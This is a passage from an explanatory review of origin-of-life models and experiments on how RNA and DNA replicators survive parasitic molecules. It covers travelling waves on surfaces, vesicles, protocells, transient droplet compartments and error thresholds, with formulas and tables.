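Harsh parasites seldom let replicases escape, and they often destroy young waves before they grow. Most new waves therefore come from waves with mild parasites, and the new waves inherit those parasites because molecules move only short distances. Unlike hypercycle spirals, these waves multiply, so selection among them can continue indefinitely.

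In the lecture notes *Eco-evolutionary dynamics*, Hogeweg calls the resulting parasites "prudent". They result from selection among waves, since a harsher mutant still outcompetes the others within its own wave. Parasites can also be too mild, because waves with very mild parasites leave little empty space between them, and harsher parasites can then spread through the whole region. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg placed parasites that folded 70 per cent of the time next to harsher ones that folded 55 per cent of the time, both with an affinity of 1, the harsher ones took over. Both kinds folded less than the 77 per cent of the time needed for stable coexistence in a well-mixed system.

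### Lasting longer or multiplying faster

Parasites with high affinity persist only if they fold much of the time, so selection among groups creates a trade-off between affinity and folding, even though the model's rules do not link the two traits. Once the parasites reached this trade-off, they continued to evolve along it.

On the surface, both traits increased. The rise in folding is surprising because folding only stops the parasite from being copied. It rose because of how waves begin. A young wave contains few molecules and plenty of empty space, so its early growth depends on how often molecules bind. Along the limit in the table, a parasite with an affinity of 1 binds less than half as often as one with an affinity of 0.55, which gives the replicases a head start. An isolated wave can last a long time, and most waves end by colliding with others, so selection mainly favours waves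 that produce many new ones. During the simulation, the waves became smaller and more numerous.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg suggest that a parasite could evolve a stable folded shape this way before the shape had any use, and that later evolution could give it a function.

Affinity and folding also increased in vesicles, but this was because folded parasites made the vesicles grow. When the researchers removed this effect by giving every vesicle with at least one parasite the same target size, both traits decreased.

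A vesicle with evolving parasites does not last long on its own, so selection in this version favoured whatever delayed its death. In a crowded vesicle, the speed at which parasites displace replicases depends on the ratio of how readily the two bind to how readily they separate, a(1 − f)/(1 − a). From the table, this ratio is about 1.1 at an affinity of 0.55 and 1.4 at 0.70. It grows without limit as the affinity approaches 1, because at 1 the pair never separates without copying. Low-affinity parasites therefore destroy a vesicle more slowly, leaving more time for chance to restore a good mixture.

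The direction of evolution reversed abruptly when the mutation rate was low. In vesicles that divided at 100 squares, affinity and folding rose when each had a mutation probability of up to about 0.06 per copy, and fell at higher rates. At low rates, selection among vesicles kept the parasites mild enough for stable coexistence. Fast internal dynamics then helped, because they returned the mixture to its steady state after a random disturbance. At high rates, the parasites became too harsh within a vesicle's lifetime, and fast dynamics only hastened its death. Larger vesicles produce more mutants, so the reversal comes at a lower mutation rate. In vesicles that divided at 1,000 squares, the traits already fell at 0.01. The original vesicles showed no reversal, because folding always helped them grow.

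### Limits on diffusion and group size

Faster diffusion and larger vesicles both weaken protection against parasites because they let more molecules interact. Larger groups differ less from one another, as in the stochastic corrector model, and they produce harsh mutants more often.

Slow diffusion also keeps many parasites away from replicases, a benefit that small vesicles lack. Without mutation, slowing diffusion greatly widened the range of parasites that the surface system could survive, while making vesicles smaller widened it only moderately. Most of this advantage disappeared once the parasites could evolve, because they evolved towards the greatest harm that the system could survive. Faster diffusion and larger vesicles then lowered the highest tolerable mutation rate in much the same way.

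Vesicles that divided at fewer than 50 squares also failed, probably because too many daughters lacked a molecule they needed. Takeuchi and Hogeweg estimate that an experiment would need about 100 replicators per vesicle, and it would also need enough vesicles. On a grid of 150 by 150 squares, with only affinity evolving, the vesicles survived a mutation probability of 0.005 but died out at 0.01.

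### How strong parasites improve replicases

The replicase could not evolve in these simulations. Colizzi and Hogeweg let it evolve on a surface and found that strong parasites made it a better replicase. Without parasites, replicases evolved to bind others at close to the lowest rate at which the population could survive. Colizzi and Hogeweg then added parasites that replicases bound β times as readily as they bound each other.

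When β was between 1.1 and 1.4, the binding rate rose only a little, and the molecules formed small, chaotic waves. When β was 1.7 or more, the rate rose to near the highest value the model allowed, and the waves became large and stable. Between these ranges, the starting conditions determined which outcome occurred. The strongest parasites also ended up less common than weaker ones, while replicases became more common.

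Strong parasites have this effect because they leave wide stretches of empty space behind them. Replicases that bind and copy each other more often fill this space faster, so they dominate the front of the next wave. Behind the front, selection still favours molecules that spend less time copying others, but those lineages are unlikely to last.

To test this explanation, Colizzi and Hogeweg removed the parasites and created empty space themselves. Every 50 time units, they cleared four patches of 200 by 200 squares on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, and the binding rate increased. When they divided the same total area into sixteen smaller patches, the population of cooperators split into two lineages, one that copied others more often and one that copied them less and became parasitic. With smaller patches, the parasitic lineage could spread beyond a cleared area before the next disturbance.

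The result changes if copying takes longer and the parasite can evolve too. When copying was instantaneous, both the replicase's binding rate and the parasite's advantage rose to their limits. Longer copying times made another outcome possible, in which parasites were weaker. When copying took at least 4 time units, about an eighth of a molecule's average life of 33, replicases bound parasites less readily than they bound each other.

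At 4.5 units, the parasites became so weak that they died out. The replicases could then die out too, because without parasites there were no waves to maintain selection for copying others. In some runs the replicases survived by producing a new parasitic lineage. When the researchers prevented the parasites from becoming too weak, both replicases and parasites persisted. Purging parasites is therefore not always best for cooperators. At 4.7 units or more, everything died out.

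These results require a surface large enough to contain the waves. Most of the models also treat parasites as a separate type, whereas copying errors would turn cooperators into parasites. In *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2008) included such errors. They simulated RNA strands of 50 letters on a surface and calculated how each would fold. Strands with a particular shape could copy others, and two strands bound if the letters at their loose ends matched.

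Each run began with a single type of replicase. At an error rate of 0.015 per letter, only that type and its mutants survived. At 0.013, a parasite evolved from it and coexisted with it. At 0.008, a second replicase appeared that used different letters for binding, which probably protected it from the parasite. The first parasite thus created an opportunity for a new cooperator. At 0.004, the second replicase had its own parasite, and all four types persisted, though their survival depended on spatial patterns.

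### Dividing the work between two strands

Hogeweg (2025) points out in *Multilevel evolution & Major transitions* that surfaces and compartments prevent collapse, but by themselves tend to keep cooperation only at the level needed for survival. Strong parasites or division of labour can raise cooperation above that level.

Every RNA replicator exists as two complementary strands, called plus and minus. *Evolutionary Conflict Leads to Innovation* (von der Dunk, Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2017) describes a spatial model in which each strand's rate of copying its own kind and its rate of copying its complement could evolve separately. The researchers added no parasites, but replicators could still evolve to copy others less.

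When molecules took fewer than 40 diffusion steps in an average lifetime, plus and minus strands each copied only their complement. At 40 to 70 steps, plus strands did all the copying and greatly outnumbered minus strands, which served mainly as templates.

The shortage of templates reduces the conflict between copying and being copied. A plus strand that rarely finds a template loses little time to copying, even if it is a good copier. The shortage also lets the population recover quickly. If a mutation makes plus strands slightly better templates, a huge number of templates becomes available at once, and the replicators can rapidly fill empty space.

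When the two strands could have different rates, the population survived diffusion of up to 70 steps per lifetime, compared with 30 when they had to share one rate. Even 70 random steps take a molecule only about ten squares from its starting point, so the population was far from well mixed. Waves that formed at 70 steps also survived an increase to 80, but a population that started at 80 died before it could form any. According to von der Dunk and colleagues, earlier simulations showed a similar benefit in compartments, where division of labour raised the largest viable protocell from 2,000 molecules to 7,500.

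### Why protocells did better in a later comparison

Takeuchi and Hogeweg did not judge whether surfaces or vesicles protect replicators better, because they saw no fair way to match a diffusion rate with a vesicle size. Shah, de Bouter and colleagues (2019), in *Survival of RNA Replicators Is Much Easier in Protocells*, designed a pair of models to compare the two and found that protocells protected replicators much better.

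Their spatial model represents something like a rock with small pores. Strands mix freely within a pore and occasionally hop to a neighbouring one. The protocells exchange no strands and divide at random, as in the stochastic corrector model, when they contain S₀ strands. In both models, new polymerases (replicases) appear at the rate

k(1 − M)pcF/V

where p is the number of polymerases, c the number of their complementary strands and V the volume. The constant k measures the speed of copying relative to the rate at which strands break down, and M is the probability that a copying error turns a cooperator into a parasite. F is a factor that slows copying when space runs out. It is always 1 in the main protocell model. In a pore that contains S strands, it is 1 − S/S₀.

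With S₀ at 10, polymerases needed a k of at least 3 to survive in protocells and about 18 to survive in pores. When copying was fast, they could survive in protocells with M, the probability that errors disable a copy, as high as 0.36, compared with 0.075 in pores. If one letter in a thousand was wrong and every error disabled the polymerase, these limits would allow strands of about 450 letters in protocells and 80 in pores.

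The gap widened when polymerases copied parasites twice as fast as cooperators. The limits on M fell to 0.2 in protocells and 0.014 in pores. In pores that could hold more than 20 strands, a few such parasites destroyed the system even if copying errors produced no others. Protocells could hold at least 275 strands and still withstand them.

Even at the best diffusion rate, with a strand hopping roughly once in its lifetime, pores tolerated an M of only about 0.07, compared with 0.32 in protocells with the same copying speed.

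Crowding explains part of the difference. A pore with nine of its ten places filled copies at a tenth of full speed, even if all nine strands are cooperators, whereas a full protocell divides and copying continues. When Shah and colleagues replaced the limit in each pore with a supply of building blocks shared by all pores, the minimum k fell almost to the protocell level. The tolerable error rate also rose, but not as far. They consider this version unrealistic because strands pile up in a few pores. Pores are probably also at a disadvantage because strands leave one at a time. A lone polymerase cannot copy itself, while a dividing protocell usually passes on several strands together.

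The pore model gave almost the same results when strands hopped to a random pore instead of a neighbouring one. Travelling waves cannot form under random hopping, so they must have contributed little to survival in this model. The model therefore provides little evidence about how well waves protect replicators on a surface.

The two comparisons also differ in what parasites do and how they arise:

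| | Takeuchi and Hogeweg | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of one site in the spatial model | One molecule | Several strands, usually up to ten |
| Origin of new parasites | Copying of existing parasites | Copying of parasites and errors in copying cooperators |
| Effect of mutation | Changes the parasite's affinity and folding | Turns cooperators into parasites |
| Vesicle or protocell without parasites | Cannot maintain its size | Grows fastest |

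The last row matters most for the apparent disagreement. Random division can free a protocell of parasites. Shah and colleagues' protocells benefited fully from this, and without copying errors they purged their parasites completely. Takeuchi and Hogeweg's vesicles needed parasites to grow or to keep their size, so they could not gain by purging them and lost one of the main advantages of enclosure.

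Shah and colleagues also explain the difference by saying that strands in the earlier model could diffuse between neighbouring compartments, but that model's rules forbid molecules to cross a vesicle boundary. Its vesicles do have neighbours and can squeeze each other out, unlike the independent protocells of the later model.

The results are therefore compatible. Waves and vesicles can both keep an evolving parasite in check, and protocells tolerate many more disabling errors than pores do. Neither study compared protocells with travelling waves when parasites both evolved and kept arising from copying errors. Pores might also do better if waves formed across them. In a preliminary simulation of fixed compartments with slightly leaky walls, Takeuchi and Hogeweg saw waves that spanned more than ten compartments.

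Both studies also assume that building blocks easily enter vesicles, which favours membranes. Könnyű and Czárán (2013), in *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability*, accept that membranes are more effective but think that mineral surfaces came first. Shah and colleagues think it quite likely that replicators were inside vesicles from the outset. They doubt that strands could move along a mineral surface without coming loose and drifting away.

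### When small groups weaken selection

Enclosure can also make it harder to preserve a useful sequence. *Error Threshold and Compartmentalization*, a talk by Takeuchi and Hogeweg, describes simulations in which each strand copied itself, so there were no parasites. At each step, a functional strand had a 0.8 probability of copying itself, and a mutant had a 0.5 probability. Without vesicles, the functional strands survived as long as fewer than about 33 per cent of their copies were mutants.

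Vesicles lowered this limit when functional strands copied themselves faster but did not otherwise help the vesicle. A fast strand can outgrow only the mutants in its own vesicle. If a small vesicle loses its fast strands by chance, it cannot regain them, and if a vesicle contains only functional strands, they have no mutants to outgrow. Slow diffusion has a similar effect without membranes, because strands then compete mostly with their own relatives.

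The limit could rise above 33 per cent if functional strands also kept their vesicle alive or made it divide. Even then, some combinations of vesicle size and death rate lowered the limit or killed the whole population. Takeuchi and Hogeweg similarly suggested that the original analysis of the stochastic corrector model may have underestimated the harm of dividing replicators into small groups, because it left out compartments that were no longer viable.

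## Temporary compartments in theory and in the laboratory

A protocell has to grow and divide in step with its contents, and controlling this may already require well-evolved replicators. Matsumura and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, transient compartmentalization, in which the compartments don't have to divide. Replicators enter temporary compartments at random, multiply there and return to a common pool when the compartments break open.

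At the start of each round, each compartment takes in a few molecules from the pool, along with building blocks for new strands. The molecules multiply until something they need runs out. Some compartments then pass on more molecules than others, either because an experimenter selects them or because they have produced more. The molecules passed on mix in the pool, and new compartments form from it.

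Pooling breaks up every mixture, so unlike a protocell in the stochastic corrector model, a temporary compartment has no daughters that inherit its composition. But temporary compartments can be much simpler. Blokhuis, Nghe and colleagues (2019) point out in *The generality of transient compartmentalization and its associated error thresholds* that building blocks enter with the founders, so they don't have to cross a membrane later. Fewer compartments also have to succeed. A population of protocells shrinks unless more than half of the daughters are viable, but a temporary compartment that makes a million copies of one founder could supply founders for a million new compartments.

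### The number of founders

Chance decides which molecules share a compartment. If the mean number of founders is λ and a fraction x of the pool is functional, a compartment receives λx functional founders and λ(1 − x) parasites on average. The two numbers vary independently. A compartment with a functional founder therefore has no parasite with probability

e^(−λ(1−x))

Suppose only a fifth of the pool is functional (x = 0.2). The table compares two values of λ from Matsumura and colleagues' experiment.

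| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty compartments | 55% | 0.1% |
| Compartments with a functional founder | 11% | 75% |
| Share of these with no parasite | 62% | 0.4% |

With many founders per compartment, most compartments contain a functional molecule, but almost all of those also contain parasites. With few founders, more than half of the compartments are empty, but those with a functional molecule are usually free of parasites.

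### A ribozyme in a million droplets

Matsumura and colleagues took a short RNA that Qβ replicase can copy and inserted an RNA-cutting ribozyme into it. The ribozyme cut a second RNA, which then glowed orange. It had no part in copying, because the experimenters supplied the replicase. A green dye showed how much RNA a droplet contained.

Each run began with 1.5 million RNA molecules in 50 microlitres of solution. The researchers divided the solution into droplets 28 micrometres across, each holding 12 picolitres and, on average, about 0.4 RNA molecules. They used about a million droplets. After three hours of copying, they collected the RNA and put 290 femtograms of it, the same mass as at the start, into fresh solution.

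The researchers compared three conditions, each in duplicate. In the bulk condition, the RNA multiplied without compartments. In the unselected condition, it multiplied in droplets, which were all pooled. In the selected condition, a machine measured each droplet's orange glow and kept only the droplets brighter than a threshold. These droplets contained working ribozymes.

In bulk, the ribozyme disappeared by round 4, displaced by shorter RNAs that copied faster. In unselected droplets, it had essentially disappeared by round 7. The share of RNA-containing droplets with working ribozymes fell from more than 87 per cent in round 1 to less than 0.05 per cent in round 9. In selected droplets, the ribozyme was still plentiful in round 9, alongside many kinds of parasite, and more than 86 per cent of the RNA-containing droplets had working ribozymes.

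The number of founders made a large difference. In one of the selected runs, ribozymes made up 78 per cent of the RNA after round 8. The researchers then ran round 9 at two dilutions. The ribozymes' share fell to 28 per cent at λ = 6.9 but rose to 83 per cent at λ = 0.6. By the formula above, a droplet with a ribozyme from this pool had a 22 per cent chance of having no parasites at λ = 6.9 and an 88 per cent chance at λ = 0.6.

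The researchers also tested whether selection could rescue a population that parasites had nearly taken over. They set λ to about 0.6 and mixed one part ribozyme with four parts of a parasite that came from the bulk runs and copied 1.46 times as fast as the ribozyme. The ribozyme's share rose from 19 to 92 per cent by round 3 and then levelled off. Some parasites remained, so the outcome was coexistence, although the researchers describe it as purging.

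### Why droplets without selection only delay the collapse

A small difference in copying speed becomes large over three hours. In *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization*, Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues (2018) estimate that one founder doubles about 21 times before the RNA outnumbers the replicase molecules in a droplet. After that, the proportions stop changing. They use Λ (capital lambda) for the number of descendants that a parasite leaves for each descendant of a ribozyme. If a parasite copies r times as fast as the ribozyme, then

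Λ = 2^(21.4(1 − 1/r))

The next table gives Λ for three parasites that Matsumura and colleagues measured. The last column shows the outcome when a droplet starts with one ribozyme and one parasite.

| RNA | Length in letters | Copying speed | Λ | Ribozymes' final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribozyme | 362 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Parasite 1 | 245 | 1.21 | 13 | 7% |
| Parasite 2 | 223 | 1.46 | 107 | 0.9% |
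| Parasite 3 | 129 | 1.71 | 473 | 0.2% |

In a pool of 90 per cent ribozymes and 10 per cent parasite 2, a single round in bulk would reduce the ribozymes to about 8 per cent. In unselected droplets with λ = 0.6, they would fall only to about 87 per cent. Every occupied droplet ends up with about the same amount of RNA, so a ribozyme without a parasite in its droplet can fill it even if it replicates slowly.

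The parasites still gain because they take over the droplets that they share with ribozymes. When rare, a very fast parasite fills a whole droplet, while ribozymes often have to share theirs with each other. Each parasite therefore leaves

λ / (1 − e^(−λ))

times as many copies as a ribozyme. This is 1.33 at λ = 0.6 and 6.9 at λ = 6.9. It is above 1 for every λ, so smaller groups slow the takeover but can't prevent it. Parasites lose ground only if their droplets are also less likely to contribute to the next round.

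### Soft and hard parasites

Selection changed which parasites were common. Matsumura and colleagues modelled ten types with different copying speeds. In bulk and in unselected droplets, the fastest type, which copied 1.6 times as fast as the ribozyme, took over. In selected droplets, the most common parasite copied only about 1.18 times as fast as the ribozyme. The researchers call these slower parasites "soft" and faster ones "hard". They confirmed in the laboratory that soft parasites were more common in selected droplets than in bulk.

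The sorter rejects droplets with a hard parasite because too few ribozymes remain, but passes those with a soft parasite. Suppose a droplet starts with five ribozymes and one parasite. If the parasite multiplies 10 times as much as each ribozyme (Λ = 10), which corresponds to replicating about 1.18 times as fast, ribozymes make up 33 per cent of the RNA at the end. If Λ is 107, they make up only 4.5 per cent. In Blokhuis and colleagues' model of the sorter, the droplet has an 84 per cent chance of passing when Λ is 10 and less than a 2 per cent chance when Λ is 107.

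Soft parasites don't need the ribozyme for copying, but they still depend on it because selection rejects droplets that lack its activity. In bulk solution, the ribozyme is only a competitor that replicates more slowly. Matsumura and colleagues suggest that soft parasites could be useful in the long run, since some might evolve new functions, as duplicated genes do.

Blokhuis and colleagues define the terms differently. For them, hard parasites arise when the replicase skips a large part of the ribozyme, which leaves a much shorter strand. Soft parasites contain errors but keep their full length, so their Λ is close to 1. By this definition, a parasite with Λ = 10 is at the lower end of the hard range. Λ also depends on how long the replicators grow. A parasite that copies 1.18 times as fast as the ribozyme leaves about ten times as many descendants over 21 doublings, but only 1.7 times as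 many over five. Opening the compartments sooner would therefore make the same parasite softer.

### Compartment size and parasite advantage

Matsumura and colleagues' model followed parasites as they arose by mutation. Blokhuis and colleagues showed that a model without mutation, with only λ and Λ as its main variables, could reproduce the order of the three experimental results. Their sorter accepts a droplet with probability

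f = ½[1 + tanh((s − 0.25)/0.1)]

where s is the final share of ribozymes in the droplet. The probability is one-half when s is 25 per cent and close to 1 when s is above 50 per cent. The sorter also makes mistakes and accepts about one in 149 droplets that contain only parasites.

These mistakes set the limits for very hard parasites, which take over any droplet they enter. When such parasites are rare, each leaves about λ times as many copies as a ribozyme if λ is large, but only one in 149 of its droplets passes, so it can spread only if λ is above about 149. When ribozymes are rare, a ribozyme survives only if it is the only founder of its droplet, which happens with probability e^(−λ). Ribozymes can then spread only if λ is below about 7. Between these limits, whichever type is common enough at the start wins.

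Parasites with a smaller advantage can coexist with ribozymes. If λ is large, this requires approximately

Λ < 1 + 19.9/λ

With 100 founders per droplet, a parasite that leaves just over 1.2 times as many descendants per round would take over.

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Parasites disappear | Very hard parasites with λ below 7 |
| The initial mixture decides | Very hard parasites with λ between 7 and 149 |
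| Ribozymes and parasites coexist | Λ = 10 with λ = 5 |
| Ribozymes disappear | Λ = 5 with λ = 10, or very hard parasites with λ above 149 |

With temporary compartments, a faster-replicating parasite can therefore be easier to eliminate than a slower one. At λ = 5, selection removes a parasite with Λ = 1,000, but one with Λ = 10 persists. In a well-mixed population, the faster parasite would take over sooner.

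The general pattern of these outcomes does not depend on a sharp sorting threshold. Blokhuis and colleagues found a similar pattern when a droplet's chance of passing rose in proportion to its share of ribozymes. The limits for very hard parasites stayed the same, because they depend only on how the sorter treats droplets that contain only ribozymes or only parasites.

The model also assumes that RNA multiplies at the same steady rate in every droplet. This seems reasonable for long strands, because copying one takes hundreds of small steps whose random delays largely average out. If adding letters is the slow part, the time to copy a strand of 362 letters varies by only about 5 per cent. It would vary far more for a replicator that copies itself in one slow random step. Such variation matters when a droplet starts with a single molecule, since an early delay could greatly reduce the final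 number of molecules.

### Mutation and a new error threshold

In their 2019 paper, Blokhuis and colleagues let ribozymes mutate into parasites during copying. The population can then no longer consist only of ribozymes, so either the two coexist or parasites take over. When parasites copy slightly faster than ribozymes, coexistence survives much higher mutation rates at small λ than at large λ.

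The case with one founder per compartment shows how this works. Suppose parasites and ribozymes copy equally fast. In a well-mixed population, no error rate above zero would then be tolerable. In compartments, a ribozyme founder produces some parasites through errors, but its compartment is still more likely to pass than one that began with a parasite. If this makes it S times as likely to pass, ribozymes can persist as long as their length L satisfies

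L ≤ ln S / (εαT)

where ε is the error rate per letter, α the copying rate and T the duration of growth. The formula resembles Eigen's, but S measures selection among compartments instead of differences in copying speed.

The product αT appears because errors accumulate at every doubling, while selection among compartments acts only once per round. With the sorter described above, S is about 9 at the limit. If one letter in a thousand is miscopied, a round of 21 doublings allows sequences of up to about 150 letters, and a round of five doublings allows about 630. Faster parasites would lower these limits. Frequent pooling therefore reduces the parasites' advantage within each round and limits how many new ones arise.

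However, small groups are not always better. Blokhuis and colleagues also considered parasites that copy more slowly than ribozymes, with no selection among compartments. Ribozymes can outgrow these parasites only if the two share a compartment. If nearly every compartment has a single founder, parasites that start alone multiply without competition, while copying errors keep adding parasites to the ribozymes' compartments, and the ribozymes die out. Takeuchi and Hogeweg found that isolation has the same disadvantage in vesicles.

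### Could nature do the sorting?

In Matsumura and colleagues' experiment, the researchers imposed the selection. The ribozyme's activity mattered only because a machine measured it. Without that measurement, the droplets would have contributed equally to the next round. The experiment therefore shows that selection among temporary groups can maintain a functional RNA, but not that natural compartments would provide this selection.

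Matsumura and colleagues argue that natural processes could select between compartments without rejecting whole compartments, as long as groups with more functional replicators contribute more molecules to the next pool than groups with more parasites. If the functional RNA were itself a replicase, groups with more of it would make more RNA.

Zadorin and Rondelez (2017) analysed selection of this kind in *Natural selection in compartmentalized environment with reshuffling*. In their basic model, a compartment's output is proportional to the total activity of its founders, which share it equally. The most active type always wins, whatever the mean number of founders per compartment (λ), but more slowly when λ is large. If a fifth of the founders are active and the rest inactive, the active share rises to 80 per cent after one round at λ = 0.6, but only to 32 per cent at λ = 6.9. The inactive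 molecules in this model benefit from others' activity but do not copy faster. Parasites that do copy faster inside a compartment can cause the active molecules to collapse instead of slowly spreading.

Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste (2019) added such parasites in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*. Their cooperator is a replicase that copies both itself and parasites. Molecules fill the compartments, replicate there and are then pooled. A parasite in a compartment without a replicase is not copied, whereas the replicase supplied in Matsumura and colleagues' droplets would have copied it. The model therefore needs no sorter or other separate selection step, because compartments without a replicase add few molecules to the pool.

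If the parasites are very hard and each compartment with a replicase makes many new strands, almost all the new RNA comes from compartments that have a replicase. It consists of replicases if there was no parasite among the founders and almost entirely of parasites if there was. The replicases' share of the next pool is therefore the probability from the founding step:

x_next = e^(−λ(1−x))

When λ is below 1, the parasites eventually disappear. At λ = 0.6, for example, the replicases' share of the pool rises from 20 per cent to 62 per cent in one round and 80 per cent in the next. When λ is above 1, the two coexist, but the share at which the replicases settle falls quickly as λ rises, from about 69 per cent at λ = 1.2 to 20 per cent at λ = 2 and 0.7 per cent at λ = 5.

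Natural selection can therefore replace the sorter in theory, but it requires much smaller groups to keep replicases common. The model also leaves out mutation. If new parasites kept taking over one in ten of the compartments that began without any, the replicases' share at λ = 0.6 would settle at about 80 per cent instead of 100.

Nothing in nature would hold λ at a suitable value. In a second version of the model, Laurent and colleagues diluted the pool by a fixed factor each round, so λ rose and fell with the population. When parasites became common, there was less copying and dilution reduced λ. Once compartments had about one founder each, the replicases recovered, followed by the parasites. With room for 60 new strands per compartment, these oscillations continued indefinitely if the dilution was slightly below 21-fold and died out if it was higher.

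### Where temporary compartments could have formed

*Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* (Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2021) reviews possible natural compartments. When salty water freezes, small pockets of liquid remain between the ice crystals. Daily freezing and thawing could close and reopen these pockets, letting in fresh building blocks. Wind over the sea could produce fine droplets that later fall back into the water. Some mixtures of large molecules also separate into droplets that dissolve and re-form as temperature or acidity changes. The water-in-oil droplets used in most experiments probably did not exist on the early Earth.

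Some of these settings also favour long strands. In one experiment that Mizuuchi and Ichihashi describe, droplets without membranes retained a 39-letter RNA but exchanged 6- and 12-letter strands with their surroundings. This could work against parasites that have become much shorter than the cooperators, but it would not help against a damaged full-length strand.

Evidence of copying in such compartments is scarce. Mizuuchi and Ichihashi's group found that droplets in a mixture of two polymers could sustain an RNA of 2,041 letters that encoded part of its own replicase, because short parasites could not move between droplets. For most other settings, the evidence that they protect cooperators comes from simulations.

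Requiring several different cooperators in each compartment would also be a problem. Matsumura and colleagues suggest that transient compartmentalization could maintain a set of unlinked replicators, but their experiment had only one functional RNA. Suppose a compartment needs three kinds of functional replicator, all equally common. If compartments receive one functional founder on average, only about 2 per cent would contain all three kinds. With six on average, about 65 per cent would, but more parasites would get in as well. Mizuuchi and Ichihashi cite earlier work in which sets of cooperating RNAs survived only within a limited range of concentrations.

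Blokhuis and colleagues think temporary compartments may have come before dividing protocells, because they consider protocell division to require special machinery, while day and night could drive a transient cycle. Koonin points out that simple lipid vesicles can grow until they become unstable and divide without any machinery. Koonin also argues, against the "replicators first" view, that sustained copying needs a steady supply of energy and building blocks, which only compartments with a metabolism could have provided. The transient models do not address this argument, since they assume that fresh building blocks are available in every round. They do show that parasites can be controlled even when the contents of compartments are pooled, whichever kind of compartment came first.

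### A DNA replicator in liposomes

Abil, Restrepo Sierra and colleagues (2024) tested temporary compartments with a different replicator in *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell*. They used a DNA molecule of about 3,200 base pairs that encodes two proteins from the virus Φ29. One protein copies DNA, and the other starts the copying at the ends of the molecule. They supplied the machinery for making proteins from the DNA and enclosed everything in liposomes, small bubbles with a lipid membrane.

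Unlike Matsumura and colleagues' ribozyme, this replicator helps to copy the DNA in its compartment. A liposome without a working copy makes little new DNA, so no machine has to measure the replicator's activity. In a preliminary test, the researchers used a mixture of 2 per cent replicator and 98 per cent DNA that had the same ends but encoded neither protein. One round in liposomes increased the replicator's share tenfold.

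Before the main experiment, recombination between two identical stretches of the original strand produced a parasitic fragment of about 1,400 base pairs. The researchers changed one of the stretches before selection began, which reduced the amount of this fragment.

In the first set of runs, λ was 0.2, so about 90 per cent of occupied liposomes would have had a single founder. After each round, the researchers broke open the liposomes, amplified the DNA by a standard laboratory method and enclosed it again. In one run, the DNA's ability to copy itself improved at least fivefold within 12 rounds. In a second run, the DNA persisted but did not improve. In a third, it improved, but DNA from the first run had contaminated the sample.

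These runs are weak evidence about parasites, because the researchers amplified the DNA outside the liposomes and, in the first run, used a gel to separate full-length strands from others. Another experiment avoided both steps between rounds. The researchers diluted the liposomes a hundredfold with fresh ones that contained no DNA, then froze and thawed the mixture so that liposomes fused, split and exchanged their contents. For comparison, they let DNA multiply in bulk and diluted it tenfold in each round.

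In bulk, short copies appeared by round 2, and the gene for the copying protein declined faster than other parts of the strand. Copying stopped at round 6. In liposomes, the full-length replicator persisted for at least five rounds, and the amounts of its genes rose and fell together. The replicator also lasted longer in liposomes when the researchers repeated both experiments with different dilutions.

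The result shows that compartments can also protect DNA that encodes its own copying proteins, even without a sorter. It does not establish stable coexistence, because five rounds are too few to rule out a delayed collapse. Matsumura and colleagues' unselected droplets still contained some ribozymes after five rounds but lost them later.

The liposomes also differed from the compartments in the simplest models. About half of the DNA leaked out during freezing and thawing, and the researchers deliberately let it keep copying outside. They also did not pool all the contents before forming new compartments. *Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) models compartments that mix only partly, so each keeps some of its composition into the next round. The paper compares the model with an experiment in which four RNA replicators rose and fell in complex cycles, and measures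 how stronger stirring made the compartments more alike.

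## Long-running droplet experiments and the effect of mixing

Norikazu Ichihashi and colleagues have kept RNA multiplying in droplets first for hundreds of hours and later for thousands, far longer than the five rounds that Abil and colleagues ran with DNA. In each round, Ichihashi's group removes some droplets at random, adds fresh ones and stirs, whereas Matsumura and colleagues sorted droplets by function. Cooperators persisted through more than a hundred rounds, but often died out in a longer experiment published in 2026.

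### An RNA that encodes its own replicase

The host is an RNA of about 2,000 nucleotides that carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase. The surrounding solution contains a translation system, the molecules *Escherichia coli* uses to make proteins from RNA. The protein made from the host's gene joins two proteins of the translation system to form the replicase, which then copies RNA. The host therefore has to serve as a template for both protein and new RNA.

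Parasites arise from the hosts. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* explains that strands sometimes recombine in a way that deletes part of the replicase gene but keeps both ends, which the replicase needs to recognise a template. The system therefore keeps producing new parasites, unlike many of the models.

The droplets are tiny drops of water in oil. In a typical round, the experimenters keep them at 37°C for five hours, then replace four-fifths of them with new droplets that contain the translation system and building blocks but no RNA. They then stir the mixture so that droplets fuse and split. RNA can enter a new droplet only if that droplet fuses with one that contains RNA.

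### How hosts get away from parasites

Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, compared this procedure with the same reaction in an undivided solution. The usual parasite had about 220 letters and multiplied much faster than the host. Before the long runs, they mixed hosts and parasites at many different concentrations and measured how each changed after one round. When both were plentiful, both declined, with or without droplets. But in a range where hosts were rare and parasites moderately common, hosts increased in droplets but not in the undivided solution.

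Their explanation has two parts, the first of which is concentration. A single molecule in a droplet with a radius of one micrometre has a concentration of 0.4 nanomoles per litre (nM), so a replicase made there can bind the RNA that encodes it. In bulk, the same few hosts would produce less than 0.01 nM of replicase, too little to bind RNA often.

The second part is separation. As in Matsumura and colleagues' work, some hosts end up by chance in droplets without parasites. Here the probability of this is e^(−p), where p is the mean number of parasites per droplet.

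| Parasite concentration | Parasites per droplet (p) | Hosts without a parasite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nM | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1 nM | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10 nM | 25 | about 1 in 70 billion |

These chances lead to a rough condition for the hosts to increase. Let G be the number of strands that a host without parasites leaves at the end of a round, and D the dilution factor, which is 5 if four-fifths of the droplets go. If hosts that share a droplet with a parasite leave almost nothing, hosts increase when

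e^(−p) G > D

G has to be above 6.4 with 0.25 parasites per droplet, and above 61 with 2.5. With 25, it would have to be in the hundreds of billions, but a droplet has building blocks for at most 10,000 strands, so hosts can only decline until dilution has reduced the number of parasites per droplet.

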